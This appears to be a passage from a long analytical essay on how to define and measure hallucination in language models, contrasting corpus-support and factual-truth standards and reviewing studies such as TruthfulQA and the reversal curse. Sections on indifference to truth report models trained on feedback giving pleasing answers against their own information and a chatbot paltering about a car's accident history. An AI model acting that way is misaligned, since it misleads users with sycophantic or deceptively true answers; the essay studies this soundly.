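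Satire is harder to classify than fiction because it copies the form of sincere news. Often readers can recognize it only by the name of the website or their familiarity with the site. If a developer's software keeps the body of the article and drops the rest of the page, the corpus contains an invented story that looks like a report. An evaluator who goes by the writer's intention would say that the corpus doesn't support the story's claims, but that judgment relies on evidence that was never in the training text. An evaluator who goes by the text alone would have to count the story as support. The second approach fits better with judging a model by the knowledge it had access to, even though the result is odd.

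### Ratings, reinforcement learning and synthetic text

Evaluators also have to decide what belongs in $\Gamma$. Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination by the "training data", but elsewhere they say the oracle is the "pre-training data and input context". Under that narrower definition, a fact that a model learns in fine-tuning has no support. Counting the text from every stage of training avoids this problem, but the later stages contain material unlike ordinary documents.

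When a model is trained on human ratings, for example, the training data includes both the response a rater prefers and the one the rater rejects, and training makes responses like the rejected one less likely. If the rejected response contained the claim that Ana was born in Quito, it would be strange to count it as support for that claim. But the preferred response isn't clearly support for its own claims either, since the rater may have liked its tone or length.

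In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses that are graded. If these count as training text, a model can create support for its own false claims. For example, it might make up a birthplace and receive a good score for a fluent answer, and the training text would then include a document that gives that birthplace. Excluding everything the model wrote prevents this but also discards real information. When a program checks answers to mathematical problems, the model learns from the scores which of its solutions were right, and that information may appear nowhere else in the data. A definition that refers only to text leaves this information out.

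Even pre-training data now includes synthetic text, which other models write. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models on Nemotron-CC, a public corpus whose makers filter web text for quality and have language models rewrite it. Nvidia reports that, averaged over ten benchmarks, models trained on this corpus score 3 and 7 points higher than models of the same size trained on two corpora that were filtered but not rewritten. But rewriting can also introduce errors. If a model rewrites a page about Ana and changes Lima to Quito, the corpus gains a claim that no person made. An evaluator could trace each rewritten page back to its original and count only what the original supports. This would separate the model's errors from the data's more cleanly, but it would no longer compare the model with the text it was trained on.

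### The Riemann hypothesis and logical closure

The logical closure of a corpus is the set of everything the corpus entails. For Ana's birthplace, the closure adds a few harmless claims, such as that she was born in Peru. In mathematics, it adds every theorem that follows from the axioms, including those nobody has proved.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the statement and proof are correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The proof contains new ideas, so no earlier training text could have included it. But according to Sutherland's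 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. These axioms have been public for years, and any corpus that includes Lean's source code contains them.

So for years many training corpora entailed the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody knew it. Suppose a model in 2024 flatly asserted that the hypothesis was true. Under full logical closure, its claim was supported, and a model that asserted the opposite was hallucinating. Yet both were guessing, and no evaluator could have told which one was hallucinating. (The claim that someone had *proved* the hypothesis was false in 2024, and no axiom supported it.) A model that confidently asserted every open conjecture would be making a supported claim whenever the conjecture happened to be a theorem.

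Full closure also removes most of the difference between the two standards in mathematics. The corpus then supports every mathematical truth provable from the axioms it contains, so the standards can differ only on questions those axioms leave open. An evaluator also cannot apply the rule mechanically, because logicians showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every claim, whether it follows from axioms strong enough for arithmetic.

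Requiring the corpus to state a claim is no better. The decisive steps of the new proof had not been written down before, so this rule would class the proof as a hallucination even though it is correct and has been checked line by line.

A workable rule has to count some inferences and exclude others. Maynez and colleagues, working on summaries, allowed anything a reader could infer from the document. That includes the claim about Peru but excludes the Riemann hypothesis as of 2024. For longer inferences, an evaluator could require the model to produce the derivation. Alpöge's proof would then pass, but a bare assertion of the same theorem from 2024 would not. This seems to be the most defensible reading of "derivable", but it makes support depend on what the model did to reach the claim, as well as on the claim and the corpus.

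### Whether models combine training documents

Does a model that trained on two documents have access to what follows from them together? Experiments give a mixed answer.

The best-known failure involves reversing a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 paraphrases. Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time. For facts it had seen only with the name first, it almost never did, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33 percent. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

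*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence is not always valid, which matters for any definition based on entailment. For example, "Ana was born in Lima" does not imply that the person born in Lima is Ana, because other people were born there too. In the experiment, each invented description applied to only one person, so the reversals were valid, but the models still failed to make them. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order in training and rules out a misunderstanding of inverse relations. The gap nearly disappeared when the training data included both orders.

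Inferring that Ana was born in Peru requires two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this kind of inference with invented characters. A model might learn from one set of training examples that Russ's wife is Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models had learned the separate facts and answered well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

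They succeeded, though, when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was already familiar from pre-training. A model that learned in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. For any real model, Ana's case is closer to Kevin's than to Russ's, because Lima's location is familiar from pre-training even though a fact about Ana may be new.

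Studies of small models trained from scratch suggest a reason for the failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the lower layers of a network correctly identified the linking item, Hay in the example above, but the upper layers could not use it to look up the next fact if that fact had appeared only alone in training. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem in their tests. The remedy seems to depend on details of the training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built networks that combined two facts almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they trained one of these networks on every token, as language models are trained, its accuracy at combining facts rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

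These models are small or fine-tuned, so their failures don't establish a fixed limit. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 can chain several well-known facts without writing any steps, and most systems let a model reason in writing before it answers. Written reasoning only partly fixes the failure to reverse a fact. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), fine-tuned models failed to reverse a fact even over many attempts. Reasoning first helped somewhat, partly because a model can propose a name and check it in the direction it learned, but having the fact in the prompt worked best.

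Models also draw inferences without being asked to. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports on an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training text had only described that behaviour. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the ability to draw such inferences also produces hallucinations. In experiments on five models, they found that a model learns to link a new fact with an implication whether or not the two are causally connected.

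A definition based on probability has trouble separating sound inferences from coincidental ones. A model may infer that Ana speaks Spanish because she was born in Lima, and the regular link between Lima and Spanish makes that inference sound. But if several people from Lima in its fine-tuning data happened to play chess, the same mechanism could lead it to claim that Ana plays chess. Frequencies in the corpus would make both claims probable. Telling them apart requires knowing that birthplace affects language but has little to do with chess, and that knowledge may have to come from outside the corpus.

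Developers can also change what a corpus states without adding outside information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models handled reversals and syllogisms better with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The researchers then had a model write out inferences from the documents in its prompt and added these to the training data, which improved the fine-tuned results. An evaluator who requires the training text to state a claim would count these inferences as supported only after they were added, while one who accepts entailment would have counted the valid ones as supported from the start.

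Counting only the inferences that a model can draw, though this might seem fairer, would make support depend on the model. The ability to draw inferences varies with a model's design, the order of words in its training text and whether it writes out its steps. The claim that Ana was born in Peru could therefore be a hallucination from one model and a supported claim from another trained on the same three documents.

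## Factual truth as the standard of correctness

Under the factual standard, a claim is a hallucination if and only if it is false. A myth learned from the training corpus therefore counts as a hallucination, but a lucky guess does not.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* puts this in symbols. Let $C(y)$ be the set of claims in a response $y$, and let $D$ be the set of all true statements about the world. The response contains a factual hallucination if

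$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : c \notin D,$$

that is, if at least one of its claims is missing from $D$. In the survey's example, a model says that Joe Biden assumed the US presidency in 2020. He won the election that year but took office in January 2021. Because one false claim is enough, a biography with a single wrong date gets the same label as one that is false throughout. Evaluators who want to tell the two apart have to count claims instead of responses.

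The survey also defines hallucination more broadly, as any response outside a set of acceptable answers to the question. It acknowledges that this definition compares wording, so a correct answer in unexpected words would count as a hallucination. An abstention would also count as one unless the set included "I don't know". Judging a response's claims instead of its wording avoids both problems.

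### Definitions in use

Huang and colleagues divide "factuality hallucination" into two kinds. In a factual contradiction, the model gets a checkable fact wrong. It may name the wrong thing, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, or state the wrong relation, such as saying that Edison invented the light bulb, which he only improved. In a factual fabrication, the claim cannot be checked against established knowledge. Their example is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The second kind stretches the factual standard to cover claims that nobody can verify as well as false ones.

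Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". By "plausible" they mean roughly that the output is not nonsense, and they say the best models rarely produce nonsense. They mention the corpus standard as a common alternative. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which used a similar definition of open-domain hallucination in 2023.

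Dictionaries also define hallucination in terms of falsehood, with different additions. The University of Cambridge (2023) announced "hallucinate" as the Cambridge Dictionary's word of the year. The dictionary's new sense of the verb requires only that an AI "produces false information". Dictionary.com chose the same word, and its definition in *Word of the Day* (2023) adds that the information is "contrary to the intent of the user" and that the AI presents it as true. Merriam-Webster's *hallucination* entry defines the computing sense as "a plausible but false or misleading response".

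The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination." Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. A footnote reports the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software, though doctors also use "confabulation" for a human symptom, the production of false memories. NIST also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output, so a true statement can be a confabulation if it departs from a supplied document.

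| Definition | What counts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | False information | None |
| *Word of the Day* | False information | Against the user's intent and presented as true |
| Merriam-Webster | A false or misleading response | Plausible |
| NIST | False content, departure from the input or self-contradiction | Confidently stated, for false content |
| Kalai and colleagues | A falsehood | Plausible |
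| Huang and colleagues, on factuality | A false or unverifiable claim | None |

Some authors use the word even more broadly. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects published definitions, a few of which include bias and even plagiarism. Even among papers on health, one defines hallucination as false information and another as responses unfaithful to the training data. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two standards, counting output as hallucination if it is factually incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by the training data. This definition includes false statements that the training data supports as well as true statements that it doesn't, so the hallucination rate is always at least as high as under either standard alone.

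### Making the reference explicit

Liu and colleagues try to bring all these definitions under one formula by having evaluators write down what they check claims against. The formula has four ingredients:

- The reference world $W = (S, H, R)$ consists of the possible states of the world $S$, the possible histories of the interaction $H$ (instructions, dialogue, logs), and rules $R$ that determine which combinations are admissible. In practice $W$ can be a document, a database or a program that simulates a game.
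- The view function $V(W, x)$ picks out the part of $W$ that is relevant to the input $x$. In the worked examples, this is the part the model can see.
- The conflict policy $P$ settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ gives each claim $c$ one of three values: true, false or unknown.

A response $y$ hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false:

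$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}.$$

This formula replaces the set of all truths in the earlier one with a chosen reference, and adds a third value for claims that the reference neither confirms nor refutes.

In the earlier example, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The reference world is the set of relevant facts in authoritative sources such as the Nobel announcements and news archives, with a rule that the official records determine the winner. The view is empty because the model has no documents in front of it and must rely on what it retained from training. The policy is that real-world facts override the model's memory. The truth function then gives "false" for the claim that Murakami won and "true" for the claim about his novels, and one false claim makes the response a hallucination.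 This holds even though the model could not look anything up, because the view does not appear in the formula. The view does help to explain errors, and retrieval works by enlarging it.

The same answer is judged differently if the reference world is a training corpus that ends in September 2023, a month before the announcement. Nothing in the corpus confirms or rules out that Murakami won, so the truth function returns "unknown", and the answer is no longer a hallucination. Bang and colleagues would still count it as one, as they did with the invented bookstore, because the corpus does not support it. To get their result, the evaluator has to assume that the corpus is complete, so that anything it does not support is false. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption. Liu and colleagues make this assumption in their summary example, where they treat the article as a complete account of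 the events. With a training corpus, however, the assumption also makes the correct claim, that Jon Fosse won, "false". The formula can therefore express the corpus standard, but only by labeling true claims "false".

The framework moves the dispute between the two standards into the choice of reference world $W$ rather than settling it, and Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They say that they do not aim to proclaim one true definition, that open questions have no single complete reference world, and that conflict policies can be subjective. They reply that evaluators make these choices anyway, usually without saying so. Stating the choices makes it less puzzling that a model can improve on tests of summaries while getting worse on tests of fact, since the two kinds of test have different reference worlds.

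That is a fair reply, and it replaces an argument about a word with the question of which reference an evaluator should use, which people can answer for a given purpose. But the framework gives no reason to prefer one reference over another, so two companies could each state $W$, $V$ and $P$ in full and still publish hallucination rates that nobody can compare.

### Who supplies the truth

The set $D$ of all true statements is a theoretical construct, so anyone who applies the factual standard must rely on a person or a source to determine what is true. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) objects to the word "hallucination" for this reason, calling it a "post-facto subjective judgement by a human". The judgement does come afterwards, but how subjective it is depends on the claim. For example, the primer reports that three versions of ChatGPT gave plausible but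 untrue answers when asked for the standard academic references on a topic in software. Any reader who checked those references in a library catalogue would also judge them untrue.

In some settings, a program can check a model's claims without a human judge. Liu and colleagues propose generating test questions from chess positions. If a model says that White can capture the black queen in one move, but a pawn blocks the capture, a program that applies the rules of chess will mark the claim false. Such settings supply unlimited questions with certain answers, but they cover little of what people ask a chatbot.

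Evaluators check most answers against a source such as an encyclopedia, and sources contain mistakes. Suppose the encyclopedia gives the wrong birth year for a composer and the model gives the right one. Under the factual standard, the model's claim is true, and an evaluator who marks it wrong has made an error that can later be corrected. If the encyclopedia is the reference world in the sense of Liu and colleagues, the claim is a hallucination relative to it, and only the choice of reference can be corrected. In published tests, researchers usually score claims against a reference world but describe the results as if they had measured factual truth.

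### Claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false

Definitions differ most on claims that nobody can check. Liu and colleagues give an example about Freedonia, a country invented for the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A model's prompt includes a document stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that Freedstadt lies on the eastern coast and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the first two claims false and the third unknown, so the hallucination rate is two out of three. The third claim also seems false, since a fictional country has no residents. Huang and colleagues count unverifiable claims as hallucinations, so their rate would presumably be three out of three.

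If unverifiable claims count as correct, a model can invent details without penalty wherever there is no public record, for instance about what Shakespeare liked to eat. An evaluator who counts them as hallucinations will sometimes mislabel a true claim, and the standard starts to resemble the corpus standard, with the whole public record in place of the corpus. Reporting unverifiable claims as a separate share avoids the choice but adds a second number to the results.

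Even when experts disagree about a question, an evaluator can often check a model's statements about who holds which view. Huang and colleagues classify statements that lack general validity as "overclaim". Their example is the statement that people widely recognise the Eiffel Tower's construction as the start of the green architecture movement. This is factually wrong because no such wide recognition exists, although whether the tower inspired green architects may be a matter of opinion.

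Many claims are true only at certain times. "The Democratic candidate is Joe Biden" was reasonable to say in early July 2024 but false by August. The truth function therefore needs a date, and the natural choice is the date of the answer, because users read an undated present-tense sentence as a statement about now. A model can avoid making a false claim about the present by stating when its information ends.

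Liu and colleagues exclude hedged claims such as "X is likely true" from their definition of hallucination unless the model commits itself to something falsifiable, such as "X is 70% likely". But a single outcome cannot refute even that estimate, because it allows a 30% chance that X is false. Evaluators can instead test a large batch of claims for calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims the model rates as 70% likely should be true. Calibration is a property of the whole batch, so evaluators cannot use it to determine whether a particular sentence is a hallucination.

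Kalai and colleagues point out that numerical hedges can be absurd in conversation, such as saying one is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. A less specific answer is often better. "Sometime in autumn" is a weaker claim than "September 30" and may be all that the model's information supports.

A model can hedge so much that its answer becomes untruthful. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* considers a question about negotiations between two countries. A model that says it is uncertain about every aspect of them avoids inventing a trade agreement, but the paper treats this answer as untruthful too if the model has some of the facts. Most evaluators would record the answer as an abstention, although "I know nothing about this" is strictly a claim about the model and can be false.

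### Fiction on request

If a user asks for a story about a dragon in Vienna, almost every sentence in the answer will be false. Under a literal reading of the Cambridge definition, the model hallucinates throughout the story. Nobody intends that result. Kalai and colleagues avoid it by exempting falsehoods that are appropriate because the user asked for fiction. NIST notes that invention may be desirable, but says this only about audio, images and video.

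Dictionary.com's condition about the user's intent correctly excludes the dragon. It also excludes a fake news report that a user requests to deceive other people, because the false report is what the user wanted, even though its readers will take it as true. That is probably the right result, since the fault lies with the user and NIST treats deliberate disinformation as a separate risk.

Another solution is to exclude sentences the model does not assert, as an evaluator of a training corpus would exclude the sentences of a novel. This works better than intent when fiction and fact mix. A user who wants a novel about Napoleon may accept invented dialogue but still expect the battle of Austerlitz to happen in 1805. The evaluator then has to decide which sentences the user would rely on, and a request for "a historical novel" may not make that clear. Kalai and colleagues give an example of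 a similar limit, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, but nothing in the prompt or the response shows that the answer is wrong.

### Whether every error is a hallucination

To many people, "hallucination" suggests something stranger than a mistake, so several definitions require a claim to be not only false but also plausible, confident, or invented. Three errors show how much these conditions affect what counts as a hallucination.

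The arithmetic slip comes from Huang and colleagues. A model solving $2x + 3 = 11$ gets $2x = 8$, which is correct, but then divides by 2 and gets $x = 3$. The wrong date is 2020, given as the year Biden took office. An example similar to the non-existent book comes from Kalai and colleagues, who asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and none of the models gave the right title or year.

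| Condition | $x = 3$ | Biden in 2020 | The dissertation title |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible | Only if the reader does not check | Yes | Yes |
| Confident in tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented | No | No | Yes |

Plausibility depends on the reader. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and that other models gave answers as high as 7. They treat these answers as hallucinations, although anyone who looks at the word can see that it has one D. A definition that strictly required hallucinations to be plausible would exclude the most blatant errors.

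Confidence can mean an assured tone or a high probability assigned to an answer, and a model can show the first without the second. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when the birthday falls. Each answer was a bare date with no sign of doubt, but the variation suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates. A definition of hallucination that requires high probability would exclude this case, even though it is a typical hallucination.

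Defining hallucination as invention fits ordinary usage best, since it covers the dissertation example and excludes the algebra slip. But it fails on wrong dates. A model that says Biden took office in 2020 has probably confused the election with the inauguration, while a model that picks a birthday at random has made one up. The two answers look alike, so a user cannot tell which process produced them.

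Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which reflect a wrong picture of the world, from bad plans and from a habit of sounding sure that training has rewarded. In one example, an agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf) has to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports pressing "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. If it describes the page correctly and presses "Cancel", it has planned badly. The distinction is useful to engineers, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which covers only claims in the output. If a model holds the right information but states a falsehood because training rewarded confident answers, the falsehood is a hallucination under the formula but an incentive error under the accompanying explanation.

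All these conditions exclude some false claims that would mislead a user. It seems better to count every false claim first, and then record whether it was invented, how confidently the model stated it and what kind of process went wrong. The cause matters because different errors need different fixes. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reliably got the letter count right by spelling the word out, but that would not help with an unknown birthday.

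### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers also reject the factual standard because they think the fault lies in how a language model produces statements, whether or not the statements are false. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever creates the right impression, which may happen to be true. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* recounts that Hicks and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in 2024 and concluded that the chatbots' activity is "bullshitting, in the Frankfurtian sense".

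On this view, the word "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. A language model computes likely continuations in the same way whether the result is true or false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) summarises a distinction that Hicks and colleagues draw between two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, while "soft" bullshit involves only a lack of concern for truth. It is much easier to defend the claim that software produces soft bullshit, since this does not require a program to have intentions.

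The objection places the fault in the process, which implies that the correct answer that Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize is bullshit as much as the wrong answer that Murakami did. Because the label applies to every answer, it cannot replace an error rate. It also needs some limit, since a pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit, presumably because engineers designed it to get them right. Whether the label fits a system therefore depends on what developers build and train it to do, which varies from one system to another.

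Fisher (2024) takes roughly this position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Fisher argues that language models can bullshit, meaning that they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the content is true. They need not do so if they have suitable guardrails, and how prone a model is to bullshitting depends on its make-up.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the problem to training on human approval. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the model learns to seem reliable, and truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes towards it. This claim is too strong, because raters can notice errors and mark them down. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods of training on preferences that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers also train models on problems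 where a program checks the answer and the reward depends only on correctness. A weaker version of the claim holds up better. *Machine Bullshit* uses a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model's statements are to truth, and finds that training with human feedback is associated with more indifference.

There is also evidence that models carry some information about truth internally. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity indicates whether a statement it generates is truthful, and others in which models trained on human feedback give an answer that pleases the user despite having information that it is wrong. These findings count against the idea that nothing in a language model tracks the truth. They do not refute the charge that models are indifferent to truth, and may support it, because a system that has the right information and outputs something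 more agreeable is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than one that has no such information.

The objection is most useful for true statements that mislead, which the factual standard does not count as errors. *Machine Bullshit* reports that training with human feedback made this practice, called paltering, more frequent and more harmful. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the chatbot, which has the repair records, replies that the car passed its inspection in March. Every claim in the reply is true, so its hallucination rate is zero, but the buyer may still come away believing something false. Merriam-Webster's "false or misleading" would cover the reply, but applying that wording requires an evaluator to judge what the buyer is likely to conclude as well as what the chatbot said.

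## Claims on which the two standards disagree

Any claim falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the training corpus supports it and whether it is true. The corpus standard and the factual standard agree on two of these cases and disagree on the other two.

| Corpus support | Truth | Example | Corpus standard | Factual standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | True | Paris is the capital of France | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
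| Supported | False | People use only 10 percent of their brains | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Unsupported | True | A guessed birthday that happens to be right | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Unsupported | False | The invented bookstore Storyhouse sells unusual novels | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

A hallucination rate can hide these disagreements, because they partly cancel. Let $s$ be the share of claims that are supported falsehoods, $u$ the share that are unsupported truths, and $f$ the share that are both unsupported and false. The two rates are then

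$$\text{factual standard: } s + f, \qquad \text{corpus standard: } u + f,$$

and they differ by $s - u$. If 100 claims include 5 supported falsehoods, 5 unsupported truths and 10 claims that are unsupported and false, both rates are 15 percent, although the standards disagree about 10 of the claims. In practice, supported falsehoods probably outnumber unsupported truths, so the factual standard should usually give the higher rate.

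### Falsehoods that the corpus supports

The usual example of a supported falsehood is the belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains, which *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* treats as a grounded error. A large corpus surely contains pages that repeat the myth as fact, but also many that debunk it. The claim is supported if one document that repeats it is enough. If support requires most documents to back the claim, it may well be unsupported, which would make it a hallucination under both standards.

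Other supported falsehoods were once true. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023. In December 2024 a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. That answer became false when Paris hosted the 2024 Games, although neither the model nor its corpus had changed. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Statements of law go out of date in the same way when a court overrules the precedent they rest on.

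Bang and colleagues' verdict holds only if "latest" means latest as of the end of the training data. A corpus that ends in September 2023 supports the claim that Tokyo was the latest Summer Olympics host as of that month. It cannot establish who the latest host was in December 2024, and it presumably contains many pages announcing the Paris Games for summer 2024. Most users would take the answer as a claim about the day they asked. On that reading, the corpus does not support the answer, and the answer is a hallucination under both standards.

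A model can also create the falsehood that a later corpus supports. Suppose a model invents a court decision, a lawyer cites it in a brief, and the brief becomes a public record. A legal blog copies the citation, and a student essay copies the blog. If a developer then trains a new model on these pages, the citation is still false, but the training text now supports it. The 2023 paper identified invented titles by searching the web for the exact title. The same search for the name of this case would now return results, so the case would be labeled as grounded.

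Publicity can slow this process. The 2023 paper mentions two New York lawyers who were sanctioned by a court after filing a brief with fictitious citations from ChatGPT. News coverage described the cited cases as fictitious, so a later corpus will contain the citations along with warnings about them, which it would lack if nobody had noticed that the cases were invented.

### Truths that the corpus does not support

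A guess is more likely to be true when there are fewer possible answers. If a model has no information about people's birthdays and names a date for each of 3,650 people, it should be right about 10 times. All 3,650 answers are hallucinations under the corpus standard, and about 3,640 are under the factual standard. If each question had only two possible answers, about half the guesses would be right, so the hallucination rate would be 100% under the corpus standard and about 50% under the factual standard.

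Academic titles follow a few patterns, so a model that combines "A Survey of" with the name of a field may well produce a real title it never saw in training. The web-search test in the 2023 paper cannot count these lucky guesses, because it gives them the same label as titles the model learned.

### TruthfulQA and learned misconceptions

Supported falsehoods are much easier to find. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the first large test of falsehoods that models learn from human writing. The paper calls these "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely given the kind of text the model was trained to predict. It contrasts them with errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). The training text gives no reason to prefer 14812, and the model gave that answer because it had not learned multiplication well enough.

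The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3. They discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model.

TruthfulQA judges answers by literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within astrology counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore score 100 percent on truthfulness by replying "No comment" to every question, so TruthfulQA also records whether each answer is informative.

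The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. The human baseline, one person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions, reached 94 percent. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21 percent of the model's answers and 87 percent of the human's. The model gave false but informative answers, the kind most likely to mislead someone, 42 percent of the time.

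Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a larger model learns its training text more thoroughly. It should make fewer errors like the one in multiplication and repeat more of what people commonly write. As a model improves at prediction, its hallucination rate on questions like these may therefore fall under the corpus standard and rise under the factual standard.

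Lin and colleagues have good but indirect evidence that the errors were imitative. If odd wording had caused the errors, similarly worded questions about ordinary facts should have caused them too. But when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into simple trivia, larger models did better. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. GPT-Neo/J showed the same pattern as GPT-3, although it had not been used to select the questions. They concede that these checks do not rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning rather than its form.

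A model can also be likely to give an answer that the corpus doesn't support. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Many documents state these laws, but few assert that real machines obey them, so an evaluator who excludes fiction would probably call the answer a hallucination under the corpus standard as well.

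Researchers often use TruthfulQA as a test of hallucination. Bang and colleagues object that it measures factuality rather than hallucination, because many of the errors it detects reflect false beliefs in the training data, and because the right answers to some questions change over time. Their objection follows from their definition of hallucination. Under the factual standard, the test measures hallucination, but only on questions that its writers chose because people get them wrong. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

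Bang and colleagues also found faults that matter under either standard. Most papers use a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model writes nothing. A program adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. This total partly reflects style, so an option in the model's usual tone can score highest even if it is false. Bang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B answer in full and compared its answers with its multiple-choice results. The model might have been factually correct on more than 200 questions that the program had marked wrong, about a quarter of the test.

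Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. One is that recreational use of cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, although the question was only about where "weed" is legal. Thailand also decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test appeared. Another reference answer is that nobody knows who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". Llama answered that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence, and the program marked this wrong. Lin and colleagues had tested their reference answers on two outsiders, who disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of them, but Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes.

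By April 2025 Bang and colleagues considered the test saturated because its questions had entered training data. A model that answers the mirror question correctly may now have learned the answer from the test itself. Publishing the test has given its correct answers support in the training text, so a high score no longer shows that a model can tell a myth from a fact without having seen the answer.

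### Tracing false claims back to the corpus

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat known misconceptions. Ravichander and colleagues instead took false claims that models had made and searched training text for their origin. They labeled an error type A if the corpus contained the correct fact, type B if it contained a source for the false claim, and type C if it contained neither. One error can be both A and B.

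The clearest figures are for invented software packages. Dolma is OLMo's training corpus, while C4 and OpenWebText are public web collections used as substitutes for the other models' training data.

| Model | Text searched | Invented package names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
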